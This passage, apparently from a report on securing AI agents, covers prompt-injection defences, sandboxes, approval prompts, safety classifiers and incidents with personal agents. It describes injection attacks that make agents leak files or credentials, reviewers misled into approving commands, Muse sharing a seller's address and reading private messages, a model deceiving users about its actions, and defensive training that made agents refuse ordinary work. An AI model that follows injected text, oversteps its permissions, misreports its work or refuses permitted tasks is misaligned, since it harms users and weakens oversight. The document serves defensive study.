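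Microsoft researchers relaxed this restriction in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025). Their system, FIDES, lets the planner choose each step after seeing the result of the previous one, and keeps outside text in variables until the planner needs it. Once the planner has read untrusted text, ordinary software blocks any action the policy then forbids. The assistant could then read Bob's email and decide what to look up, but would need permission before sending anything to a stranger. FIDES can therefore attempt more kinds of task than a system that fixes the whole plan in advance, but an injection can influence which of the allowed actions the planner chooses.

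### The Rule of Two and narrower designs

A team that doesn't want to build an interpreter can follow a simpler rule. Meta advises that, within one session, an agent should do no more than two of three things: process untrustworthy input, have access to private data or sensitive systems, and change something or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, such as human approval.

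An assistant that takes an address from Bob's email and sends him a private report has all three properties covered by Meta's Rule of Two, because it reads untrusted input, accesses private data and communicates externally. Under the rule, the user has to approve the message even if they have used the address for years, unless the developers have limited the assistant to trusted recipients. CaMeL can tell a familiar address from an unfamiliar one because it tracks individual values, whereas Meta's rule considers the whole session. But a team can apply Meta's rule in an afternoon by checking a list of the agent's tools.

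Meta allows an agent to change its combination of properties during a session. For example, a research assistant could browse the web and then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens the company's files. Any hostile text it picked up online would still be in its context, but it could no longer send the files anywhere.

Meta acknowledges that the rule addresses only the worst consequences of injection. An agent with two properties can still give the user false information, make its own mistakes or have more access than it needs. The rule works least well for agents that run in the background, because nobody is available to approve their actions.

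Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the stricter principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They describe six designs that follow this principle to different degrees, and CaMeL is an example of the one they call code-then-execute.

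| Design | How an email assistant would use it | What remains open or is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | It turns a request into one of a few fixed actions and never reads the results | Hostile mail has no effect, but the assistant can't summarize mail either |
| Plan-then-execute | It fixes its list of tool calls before reading any mail | Hostile mail can change what a planned message says |
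| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each email and returns, say, only yes or no | A hostile email can get itself put in the wrong category |
| Dual LLM | A model with tools handles outside text only through variables | An attacker can change a variable, such as an address |
| Code-then-execute | It writes a program before reading any mail | Hostile mail can still alter text inside a permitted message |
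| Context-minimization | It removes the user's request before writing the answer | Hostile text in the retrieved mail stays in view |

The right design depends on the request. For "send today's schedule to my boss", a fixed plan is enough, because the user has named the recipient and a hostile calendar entry can only change the contents of the message. For finding all the invoices in an inbox, the map-reduce design is better, because each hostile email can affect only its own classification. A product could use several designs and choose one for each request, provided that it chooses before reading any outside text.

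Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also considered asking the user to approve every message. This is not much of a burden on a desktop computer, because people expect to look over an email before sending it. It is much harder for someone talking to the assistant through a smartwatch. Even a careful reader can miss confidential data that an attack has hidden in a draft.

### The case for defending the model

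All these designs make the assistant less general. Developers have to know in advance which steps depend on outside text, and users have to phrase requests accordingly. A model that could reliably recognize hostile instructions wouldn't need these designs. It could read Bob's email, find that he needs two documents instead of one, and ask the user about anything odd. The company wouldn't have to write policies or pay for a second model.

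Training can also reduce harms that the designs don't prevent. A better-trained model is less likely to repeat a false claim in a summary or pick the planted address from an old conversation, and CaMeL's interpreter can't detect either error.

One objection is that training makes agents overly cautious. When He and colleagues trained another small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to imitate safe behaviour on the two existing attack collections, its completion rate on AgentDojo's ordinary tasks fell from 40% to about 16%. Their own method, PIPETTE, largely avoided this problem. Qwen3-4B completed 62% of ordinary tasks before PIPETTE's training and 65% after it. The difference is only three tasks, but it shows that training agents to resist attacks doesn't have to make them much less useful for ordinary tasks, at least in small models.

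The more serious objection is uncertainty, because a test shows only that certain attackers failed, and a better one may succeed later. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it unlikely that general-purpose agents built on the current kind of language model can offer reliable guarantees. With CaMeL, an attacker who fully controls the quarantined model still can't add a tool call to the program, because the interpreter doesn't execute instructions from that model. But CaMeL hasn't been tested in the same way as the defences it is meant to improve on, since Nasr and colleagues did not include it among the 12 they studied. Five of CaMeL's ten authors also worked on that study, so they know how such defences fail, but they are not neutral judges of CaMeL.

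How much certainty a company needs depends on what a hijacked assistant could do. If the assistant can only sort mail into folders, the user can undo the damage, and a well-trained model that is rarely hijacked may be enough protection. If it can send out contracts, one successful hijacking in ten thousand attempts may be too many. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises companies to trace how untrusted text could lead to a serious action and to place an independent limit between the two. It adds that even when each outgoing message needs approval, the agent still has access to sensitive records and might disclose them in some other way.

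## Coding agents in sandboxes and the limits of human approval

A coding agent needs wider access than an email assistant because its job is to run commands on a developer's computer. Suppose the shop's website shows some customers the wrong delivery date, and a developer asks an agent to fix it. The agent traces the bug to the way the code handles time zones and decides to use a package, which is ready-made software that somebody else maintains. It has to download the package from a public registry, install it, edit the code, run the tests and send the change to the company's code server.

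Most of these steps are routine. Installing the package is the riskiest, because it puts a stranger's code on a computer that may also hold credentials like the one that let an agent delete PocketOS's database. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex offer three controls that companies can combine: having a person approve each command, letting the agent work freely inside a sandbox, and having a second model approve or block the agent's actions.

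### A person approves each command

Claude Code could originally read files freely but needed human approval before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. Fixing the delivery dates might take seven prompts: one to install the package, two for edits, three for test runs and one to send the change. Each takes only seconds to answer, but the agent waits until somebody does. If the developer goes to lunch just before the first prompt, the work stops for an hour.

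Anthropic first reported that users approve about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the rate at 97%. A high rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly every prompt if nearly every command were safe.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

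This decline is known as approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them. But fatigue can't be the whole explanation, since testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. The testers had no code of their own at risk, so developers at work may be more careful. Anthropic also sells the automatic alternative that it compared with the testers. It doesn't say in its post whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who got past 50 prompts may just have been the ones who clicked fastest.

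Prompts can also be hard to judge because they show a command rather than its effect. A request to run a setup script, for example, gives the script's name but not its contents. Similarly, the developer who approves the time-zone package isn't shown what the installer will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both).

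Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem to be much more careful about approving its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully review most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approve at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who knew of security incidents or bad practices involving agents were more likely to approve without a close look than those who didn't (70% against 43%), so warnings alone may not help.

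Frequent approval prompts also lead people to turn them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the prompts disabled. At OpenAI, a sizable minority of Codex users had a standing rule that allowed every command beginning with "python", which covers almost any program an agent might write. A company that requires approval for everything may therefore get less oversight than it intended.

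### What a sandbox limits

A sandbox replaces many of these prompts with fixed limits. The operating system enforces them on the agent's commands and on any program those commands start, whatever the model does. According to Anthropic, sandboxed commands in Claude Code can by default write only to the project's folder and a temporary one. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a similar rule for Codex, which also blocks the agent's writes to the folder that holds the project's version history.

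The network limit works through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards requests to approved internet addresses and refuses the rest. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why neither limit is enough alone. If an agent can read the developer's passwords and reach any address, a prompt injection can make it send the passwords to an attacker. If the agent can't reach the network but can write to any file, it can alter one that another program later runs without restrictions, and that program can use the network.

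An agent also can't leak a password that never enters the sandbox. When Claude Code runs on Anthropic's servers, the agent has only a limited credential for a second proxy, which relays its requests to the code server. To submit the delivery-date fix, the agent sends it to this proxy with the limited credential. The proxy checks the credential and confirms that the change is going to the agreed branch (a separate line of work within the project). It then adds the real credential and sends the change to the code server.

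The sandbox gets in the way when the agent needs a new package. Codex has network access turned off by default, so on a developer's own computer it has to ask before downloading anything. Its cloud version installs a list of packages during a setup phase with network access, then removes any secrets and normally goes offline before the agent starts. If the agent discovers halfway through that it needs a time-zone package that isn't on the list, the developer has to add it and start again, give the agent network access, or accept a repair without it.

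Claude Code's sandbox asks the user the first time a command needs a new address. Approving a package registry's address avoids later prompts, but it also gives commands access to every other package there. After an outsider reported a flaw in Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, the company came to see an approved address as permission to use every function behind it. Cowork needed access to Anthropic's servers, and hidden instructions in a file could make it upload the user's files to an attacker's account there. Anthropic's proxy now accepts only requests that carry the session's own credential.

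Among Anthropic's users, the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. But the agent can still damage the project's files, and tests that need an outside database will fail until someone allows the connection. Claude Code's sandbox is also off by default, and it covers only shell commands, while the agent's file-editing tools follow permission rules instead. A company that wants a single boundary around everything has to run the whole agent in a container or virtual machine, which takes more work to set up.

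### A classifier in place of the person

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, the classifier, decides whether each risky action may go ahead. Auto mode became the default for interactive sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026, and Anthropic has since extended it to its other plans. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without review. The classifier checks most other actions, including shell commands and web requests. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the text that its tools return, so those explanations can't influence its decisions and text from a hostile web page can't reach it directly.

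Each check has up to two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans toward blocking, so it stops 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower second stage then reasons through the actions the first one flagged. This reduces the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4%, but raises the share of dangerous actions that get through from 6.6% to 17%.

The default rules allow the agent to install packages that the project already lists. The time-zone package isn't among them, so the classifier may have to judge whether a request to fix delivery dates covers adding it. The developer can make that easier by naming the package in the request. If the classifier blocks the installation, the agent receives the reason and tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to take over. The agent can therefore usually retry after a needless block without waiting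 for the developer.

Codex's version, Auto-review, examines only actions that already need approval, mostly because they would leave the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them, and the other 720 went to the reviewing model, which approved 713 and refused seven. The agent found a safer route after four of the refusals and stopped to ask a person after the other three. Without Auto-review, people would have faced 720 prompts. For companies with too many routine requests, OpenAI's *Auto-review* recommends adjusting the sandbox first, rather than teaching the reviewer to keep approving them.

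The number of dangerous actions a classifier misses depends heavily on the test. Anthropic tested with real actions by its own staff's agents and synthetic attempts to send data out. The safety company Apollo Research attacked auto mode with synthetic cases before and after Anthropic improved it. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as to clean up branches or cancel jobs, without saying exactly which ones.

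| System and test | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, 10,000 real tool calls | — | 0.4% |
| Claude Code, 52 real actions that exceeded the request | 17% | — |
| Claude Code, 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% | — |
| Claude Code, Apollo's attacks after the improvements | 7% | — |
| Claude Code, 253 actions in Ji and colleagues' test | 81.0% | 19.8% |
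| Codex, synthetic actions that exceeded the request | 9.7% | — |

The 17% comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. The same error may also help explain the 81%, since Ji and colleagues wrote their requests to leave the extent of the user's permission unclear. Anthropic has changed the classifier since Ji and colleagues tested it in April, so the 81% may be out of date. Still, a developer who asks an agent to "clean up the old servers" shouldn't rely on the classifier to identify which servers they meant.

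Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same 1,053 dangerous commands, including 800 that the paid testers had approved. The testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed, so using both would have raised the total to 943 (89.6%). A tired reviewer adds very little to a classifier, at least when the danger is as clear as it was in that experiment.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety software had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The two groups had different users doing different work, so the gap may not be entirely due to auto mode.

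Anthropic also commissioned a test of prompt injection, in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on its latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even without auto mode, so most of the resistance probably comes from the models themselves. Willison (2026) wants more independent confirmation before he accepts that Anthropic has solved the problem. He has in mind attacks in which a malicious package contains instructions for the agent, and the time-zone package carries the same risk.

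A classifier that compares actions with the user's request also fails if an attacker controls the request. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that asked it, among routine steps, to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access protect against such an attack, because the instruction appears to come from the user. OpenAI warns that Auto-review is no guarantee, since its testers sometimes misled the reviewer into approving commands.

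### Asking only about irreversible actions

A team can also keep human approval but ask for it less often. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of them harmful. A tired reviewer who checks every action and catches 70% of the harmful ones stops seven and lets three through. At five seconds per action, the review takes almost 14 hours. The 70% figure is generous, because at the paid testers' rate between eight and nine of the ten harmful actions would go through.

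Now suppose that only 100 of the actions are irreversible, including five of the ten harmful ones, and that the agent asks for approval only for those 100.

| What the person reviews | Share of harmful actions caught | Prompts | Irreversible harmful actions that run | Reversible harmful actions that run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 70% | 10,000 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Irreversible actions only | 70% | 100 | 1.5 | 5 |
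| Irreversible actions only | 90% | 100 | 0.5 | 5 |

More harmful actions run, but permanent damage does not increase, and it falls if the reviewer pays closer attention. With 100 prompts, the reviewer could spend a minute on each and finish in under two hours. The company then has to notice and undo the five reversible mistakes, which may take longer than answering the prompts would have.

The software also has to identify which actions are irreversible, which can depend on the circumstances. Deleting a file can be undone if the project's version history holds a copy, but not if nobody has saved one. Claude Code therefore gives its classifier information about any unsaved changes before a command that might discard them. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that approval prompts make it clearer whether an action can be undone. It also advises against treating repeated approvals as a lasting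 preference, because they may only reflect fatigue.

Showing people fewer approval prompts doesn't necessarily make them more attentive. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action, and a second had an automatic reviewer. The third set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something.

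The group with rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but blocked 20 percentage points fewer of the excessive actions than the group that reviewed every action. Members of the group with rules had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions themselves. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that ran. Eighteen prompts are too few to tire most people, so the experiment can't show how much a developer who faces hundreds a day would gain from seeing fewer.

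### Whether human approval should last

Pan and colleagues suggest that human approval may last as a deliberate design principle rather than a temporary fix for weak models. In the deployments they studied, people supplied business knowledge and judged work that automatic tests could not check. But most of those agents worked in short runs, whereas a coding agent may take hundreds of steps.

Trębacz and colleagues argue that human approval can't keep up, because a developer with a team of agents can't have them all stop every few minutes. If one agent takes an action every ten seconds and 7.2% of its actions need approval, as in OpenAI's example, it produces about 26 prompts an hour. Ten agents produce about 260, or one every 14 seconds. With Auto-review, the same ten agents would stop for human approval about once an hour. Anthropic adds that as agents write more complicated commands, people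 find it harder to notice when one is going off course.

The two views are easier to reconcile if people approve plans instead of commands. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of permission requests, but 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. Many of the rejected plans were probably safe and just not what the user wanted, but users evidently exercise judgment when they can see what they are agreeing to. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task, and 34% when it was about to run a risky command. Developers in the survey who inspect the exact code changes are also less likely to approve several kinds of risky action.

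Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its experiment doesn't undermine that advice, because the experiment tested quick answers to a stream of prompts rather than an engineer's review of one important change to a familiar system.

For the delivery-date bug, the developer's most useful decision is whether the shop should depend on the new package. To decide, the developer needs to find out who maintains it and whether the company already uses something similar. If the agent has installed the package only inside a sandbox that holds no passwords or customer data, the developer can make this decision when reviewing the finished change, and the agent doesn't have to wait.

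## Personal agents used by millions of people

A personal agent has to work in its user's real mail, calendar and shopping accounts, so its mistakes affect people immediately, whereas a developer can keep a coding agent in a sandbox and review its changes before anyone depends on them. Meta released Muse, a free personal agent, in the United States on September 8, 2026, and OpenAI released its own, Dots, to paying ChatGPT users on September 29. Reuters reported in mid-November that people had downloaded Muse more than ten million times (Paul, 2026, *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*).

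### What Dots and Muse may do

OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, each have their own computer and browser on OpenAI's servers and keep working between conversations. A dot can schedule meetings, arrange travel and debug computer systems, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. When it has no task, it reads the user's connected apps and looks for ways to help. Reynar (2026), in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, notes that this background research uses read-only tools, so the dot can't change anything at this stage. One early tester's dot noticed that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice, and sent it after he approved.

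Users decide what else a dot may do without asking, and OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* says they can pause it at any time. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also lists rules that users set and a separate check before a dot acts.

Since December 2, a dot has been able to sign in to websites with the user's saved passwords, if the user approves. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) explains that with the password manager 1Password, the model never sees the password. But the dot stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the browser's cookies. If a web page hijacks the dot with a prompt injection during that time, the attacker doesn't need the password to use the account. OpenAI says its protections reduce this risk but don't remove it.

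Purchases have a stricter rule. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a payment system in which the agent never gets the card number and every purchase requires a security check. Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026) reports that the user reviews the items and total, picks a card, and confirms with a fingerprint or face scan. OpenAI expects to let users delegate more of this process over time.

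Muse also works towards its user's goals between conversations. Meta says Muse can fill out forms and negotiate for people (Ortutay, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, 2026). It can compare gifts after the user closes the app, but Meta says each purchase needs separate approval, even if the user has connected the shop and saved a card (GeekRadar, *Meta launches Muse in the UK*, 2026).

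Both companies therefore ask the user for confirmation when money leaves their account. Messages can do as much harm as payments, but with messages one permission may cover a series of actions that the user never sees.

Some companies don't want to rely on these controls. Ma (2026) reports in *This seems like an extreme privacy violation* that JPMorgan Chase won't let agents act in customers' accounts and that Amazon won't let Muse shop on its site. Their customers lose the convenience of using an agent there, even if their agents would have made no mistakes.

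### Who bears the loss

Muse's terms of service hold users responsible for what the agent does, according to Paul. Meta revised its UK terms in talks with the Competition and Markets Authority, the consumer regulator, before launching Muse there in November. Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026) says the regulator didn't detail the changed clauses. But Bambridge (2026), in *Meta’s UK rollout for its Muse AI agent*, compared the UK and US terms for Politico and found that Meta is liable for more of Muse's mistakes in the UK.

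Buyers who use ChatGPT Wallet keep their card's usual protections for eligible disputes. Approving a purchase by fingerprint helps them catch mistakes, but it also leaves a record that they agreed to the payment. That record may make it hard to argue later that the agent bought the wrong thing.

Many other actions have no equivalent of a refund. Pausing a dot stops its next action but doesn't recall an email it has already sent to a client, and a card company's rules don't cover the loss if the client leaves because of that email.

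### What has gone wrong so far

In late September the Toronto technology reviewer Matt Robb let Muse handle messages from buyers of a keyboard he was selling on Facebook Marketplace. He had entered his address as the pickup location. Without Robb's knowledge, Muse accepted a lower price, sent a buyer the address and arranged a visit. When the buyer wrote that he was outside, Muse replied as if Robb were at home. The buyer waited about 20 minutes and left, according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), which cites the Guardian's review of the messages.

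Robb had allowed Muse to reply to buyers but expected it to ask again before anyone visited. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) reported that Meta was investigating and that it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions. If it hadn't, the permission was too broad, because one setting covered both answering a question about the keyboard and telling a stranger where Robb lives.

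Robb says he then told Muse to stop sharing the address, but it sent the address again when he tested it with friends (Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Muse Said He Was Home*). As with PocketOS's written rules, the instruction influenced the model, but nothing enforced it. A messaging tool could have enforced it by removing the address from every draft until Robb approved a visit.

Paul reviewed more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta's employees described unwanted behaviour. Muse reminded one employee to answer her sister's message on Signal, a messaging app she hadn't connected to it. Signal encrypts messages as they travel between phones, but the receiving phone has to display them in readable form. Reuters reproduced the access with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute. On an Android phone, Muse read the message from the phone's notifications. On an Apple laptop, it used screenshots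 and tools meant for people with disabilities.

Meta's spokesperson said Muse can reach other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant. But one employee had found notification access switched on by default. Even users who knowingly allowed this access might not realize that it let the agent read their private messages.

Other employees got messages about childcare, product orders and bank balances that had nothing to do with them. One of them, who used Muse for fishing forecasts, received two bank balances although he had never discussed banking with it. Muse may have leaked another user's private data, or it may have made the balances up, in which case a user could still have relied on a false figure.

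Meta says many of these messages were made up and that it has fixed the problem. Ma's article treats this as confirmed, but Reuters couldn't establish whether the balances were real. Meta can check this better than outsiders by comparing the messages with the accounts on its servers, but outsiders have to rely on what it reports. Meta's employees also test versions of Muse that the public doesn't get, so their posts can't show how often users have the same problems.

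### One error in a million actions

If ten million users each have an agent take ten actions a day, and one action in a million goes seriously wrong, the agent makes 100 serious errors in 100 million actions every day. These numbers are hypothetical and don't estimate the record of Muse or Dots. The example assumes that every user is active daily, for instance, but only about a quarter of the people who set up Muse accounts return each day.

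At that rate, a single user has about a 0.4% chance of a serious error in a year, or one every 274 years on average. Nearly all users could honestly recommend the agent, but the company would have to deal with 36,500 serious errors a year. The shop with a thousand refund requests a day, at five steps each, would have such an error about once every 200 days.

The acceptable error rate falls as the number of users rises. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters to expect a mass-market product for billions of people someday, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a summary of reporting by Platformer. If a billion users each took ten actions a day, one serious error per million actions would mean 10,000 serious errors a day. To keep the number at 100, the company would have to reduce the rate to one in 100 million.

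Asking users to confirm an agent's actions reduces mistakes only when the action requires confirmation and users read what they approve. Muse's message to Robb's buyer involved no purchase, so Meta's confirmation rule for purchases would not have applied to it.

### Why testing can't show such a low rate

If an agent fails with probability *p* on each of *n* independent trials, it has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of completing them all without a failure. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for small *p* gives about −ln(0.05)/*n*, or about 3/*n*. A company therefore needs about 300,000 trials without a failure to show a failure rate below one in 100,000, and about three million to show a rate below one in a million.

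One failure in the series raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the company needs about 474,000 trials in total to reach the same conclusion. Even an agent with a true failure rate of one in a million, a tenth of the target, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300,000 trials.

A company can run 300,000 trials quickly on many computers at once. Judging the results is harder, because an agent can report success after doing the wrong thing. A person who spent one minute on each trial would need 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work. Software can do most of the judging if the right result is a known change to a database, but it can't easily decide whether a reply gave a stranger too much information.

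The trials also have to resemble real use. If a tester gives the agent an inbox with one contact named Bob, while a real user might have three, the trials won't show how often the agent picks the wrong Bob. Repeating the same scenarios doesn't help. Suppose the 300,000 trials consist of 300 scenarios run a thousand times each, and the agent either always succeeds or always fails on a given scenario. The company then has only 300 independent observations, and the bound on the failure rate is one in 100 instead of one in 100,000.

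Testing before release works much better for common faults than for rare ones. The day before it launched Dots, OpenAI announced that it had scrapped a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had done. Dots launched with the older GPT-6 Astra instead. If a model deceives users in one task out of a hundred, a test of a thousand tasks will almost certainly reveal it, provided somebody checks the agent's claims against its actions.

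GPT-6.1 Astra also shows that a newer model can be worse in a way that matters to users. Each update therefore weakens the evidence from earlier tests and months of use. Some of that evidence still applies, since the tools and permissions may stay the same. But three million actions that the old model completed without incident may not count as three million for the new one. Some companies keep an older model because an upgrade can break an agent that works.

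### Staged release, monitoring and rollback

A company can release an agent or update to a few users first to limit the damage from faults it missed. OpenAI opened ChatGPT Wallet only to US subscribers on its Pro plan, to learn from them. Dots also started on more expensive plans and reached the cheaper Plus plan in December. For large organizations, OpenAI let administrators try Dots first, then made Dots available on November 18 unless an administrator opted out.

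Suppose an update in the same example raises the rate of serious errors from one in a million to one in 10,000, and the company takes six hours to notice the problem and withdraw the update.

| Share of the ten million users who get the update | Serious errors a day at the normal rate | Serious errors a day with the faulty update | Errors before withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 10 | 2.5 |
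| 1% | 1 | 100 | 25 |
| 100% | 100 | 10,000 | 2,500 |

A small first stage prevents most of the harm from a fault this large. But at the normal error rate, 0.1% of users would have to use the agent for about 30 days to give a 95% chance of seeing even one error. A company that moves to the next stage after a week without errors has learned little about rare ones. Early users may also differ from later ones. Someone who pays for the Pro plan probably checks an agent's work more closely than someone who got it free with a messaging app.

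Live monitoring covers everyone who uses the agent, so it can find faults too rare to appear in a small group. It only detects faults that leave a sign, such as a disputed payment or a complaint. If users report one serious error in ten, 100 errors a day produce about ten reports, and that number will vary by chance between roughly 4 and 17. A fault that raises the error rate by half would bring the average to 15 reports a day, which is still within that range. The company would need a week or more of reports to be confident that something had changed.

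Monitoring also misses harm that users don't notice. The employee who got the Signal reminder learned of the access, and could report it, only because Muse mentioned the message. Engineers could look for such access in the agents' records, but then more people would read users' private data.

Rollback, which means returning to an earlier version, stops a known fault before engineers understand it, but it doesn't detect faults. It works only if the earlier version didn't have the fault. Returning Muse to an older model wouldn't have kept it out of Signal if that model had the same access to notifications. The remedy then is to change the permission, as Apple did when it gave people more control over agents' use of their data after a columnist accused Muse of reading private chats.

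Rolling back an agent also doesn't undo what it has already done. Even if Meta had withdrawn Muse the same afternoon, the buyer would still have had Robb's address. If the agent remembers its users' preferences, the restored version may also read false notes that the faulty one saved.

### Failures that many users share

An average of 100 serious errors a day could come from 100 unrelated errors every day, or from 99 days with none and one day with 10,000. A support team that can help 100 people a day could handle the first pattern but not the second.

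Agents that run on the same model with the same instructions are likely to make the same mistakes. According to Ma, a member of Meta's AI team blamed the stray messages about money on built-in prompts meant to engage users between sessions, and added that the made-up content tended towards uncomfortable topics such as finances and security. Every Muse agent with those prompts could produce similar messages. Meta runs each agent in its own virtual machine, which can keep users' data separate but doesn't make the agents' errors independent.

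An outside change can have the same effect. If a large shop redesigns its checkout page so that the monthly price looks like the full price, thousands of agents may misread it on the same morning. A prompt injection on a popular page can also hijack many agents that share a weakness. Having many users adds very little safety in these cases, because a second copy of the same agent will probably make the same mistake.

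Faults shared across users' agents can be easier to fix, because a company that finds a bad prompt can remove it for everyone at once, whereas a firm with 10,000 human assistants would have to correct each of them. Shared faults are also easier to notice than scattered ones because they produce many similar complaints.

### Errors that agents pass to each other

Agents that work in teams can also spread errors through shared plans. If one agent writes a plan with the wrong deadline and 20 others work from it, all 20 results will be wrong, even if each agent followed its instructions perfectly.

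Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) published an early catalogue of such problems, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They studied seven open-source systems in which several agents divided up a task, and found failure rates between 41% and 87%. Human experts identified 14 kinds of failure in 150 records of runs. Just over two fifths of the failures came from system design, such as unclear roles or agents that failed to recognise when to stop. About a third came from poor coordination, and the rest from missing or inadequate checks of the result.

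In one example, an agent responsible for a phone app had the information that the login name must be a phone number, but didn't pass it on to the agent in charge. Although both agents could log in, neither sent the query that would have solved the problem, and the agent in charge kept trying an email address until the task failed.

Those failure rates are now mainly of historical interest, because the systems used models such as GPT-4o and performed different tasks. In 2026, Axiom directed dozens of agents to formalize the classification of finite simple groups, and they finished this far larger job in 24 days. Lean rejected any invalid step, so the agents could build on each other's accepted results without having to trust each other.

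Personal agents rarely have a check that would catch a misunderstanding passed from one agent to another. If one agent chooses a flight and another books it, ordinary software can confirm that the price matches the amount the user approved. But if the first agent misunderstood which weekend the user meant, the software can't detect the mistake, and the second agent will book the wrong weekend without any sign of an error.
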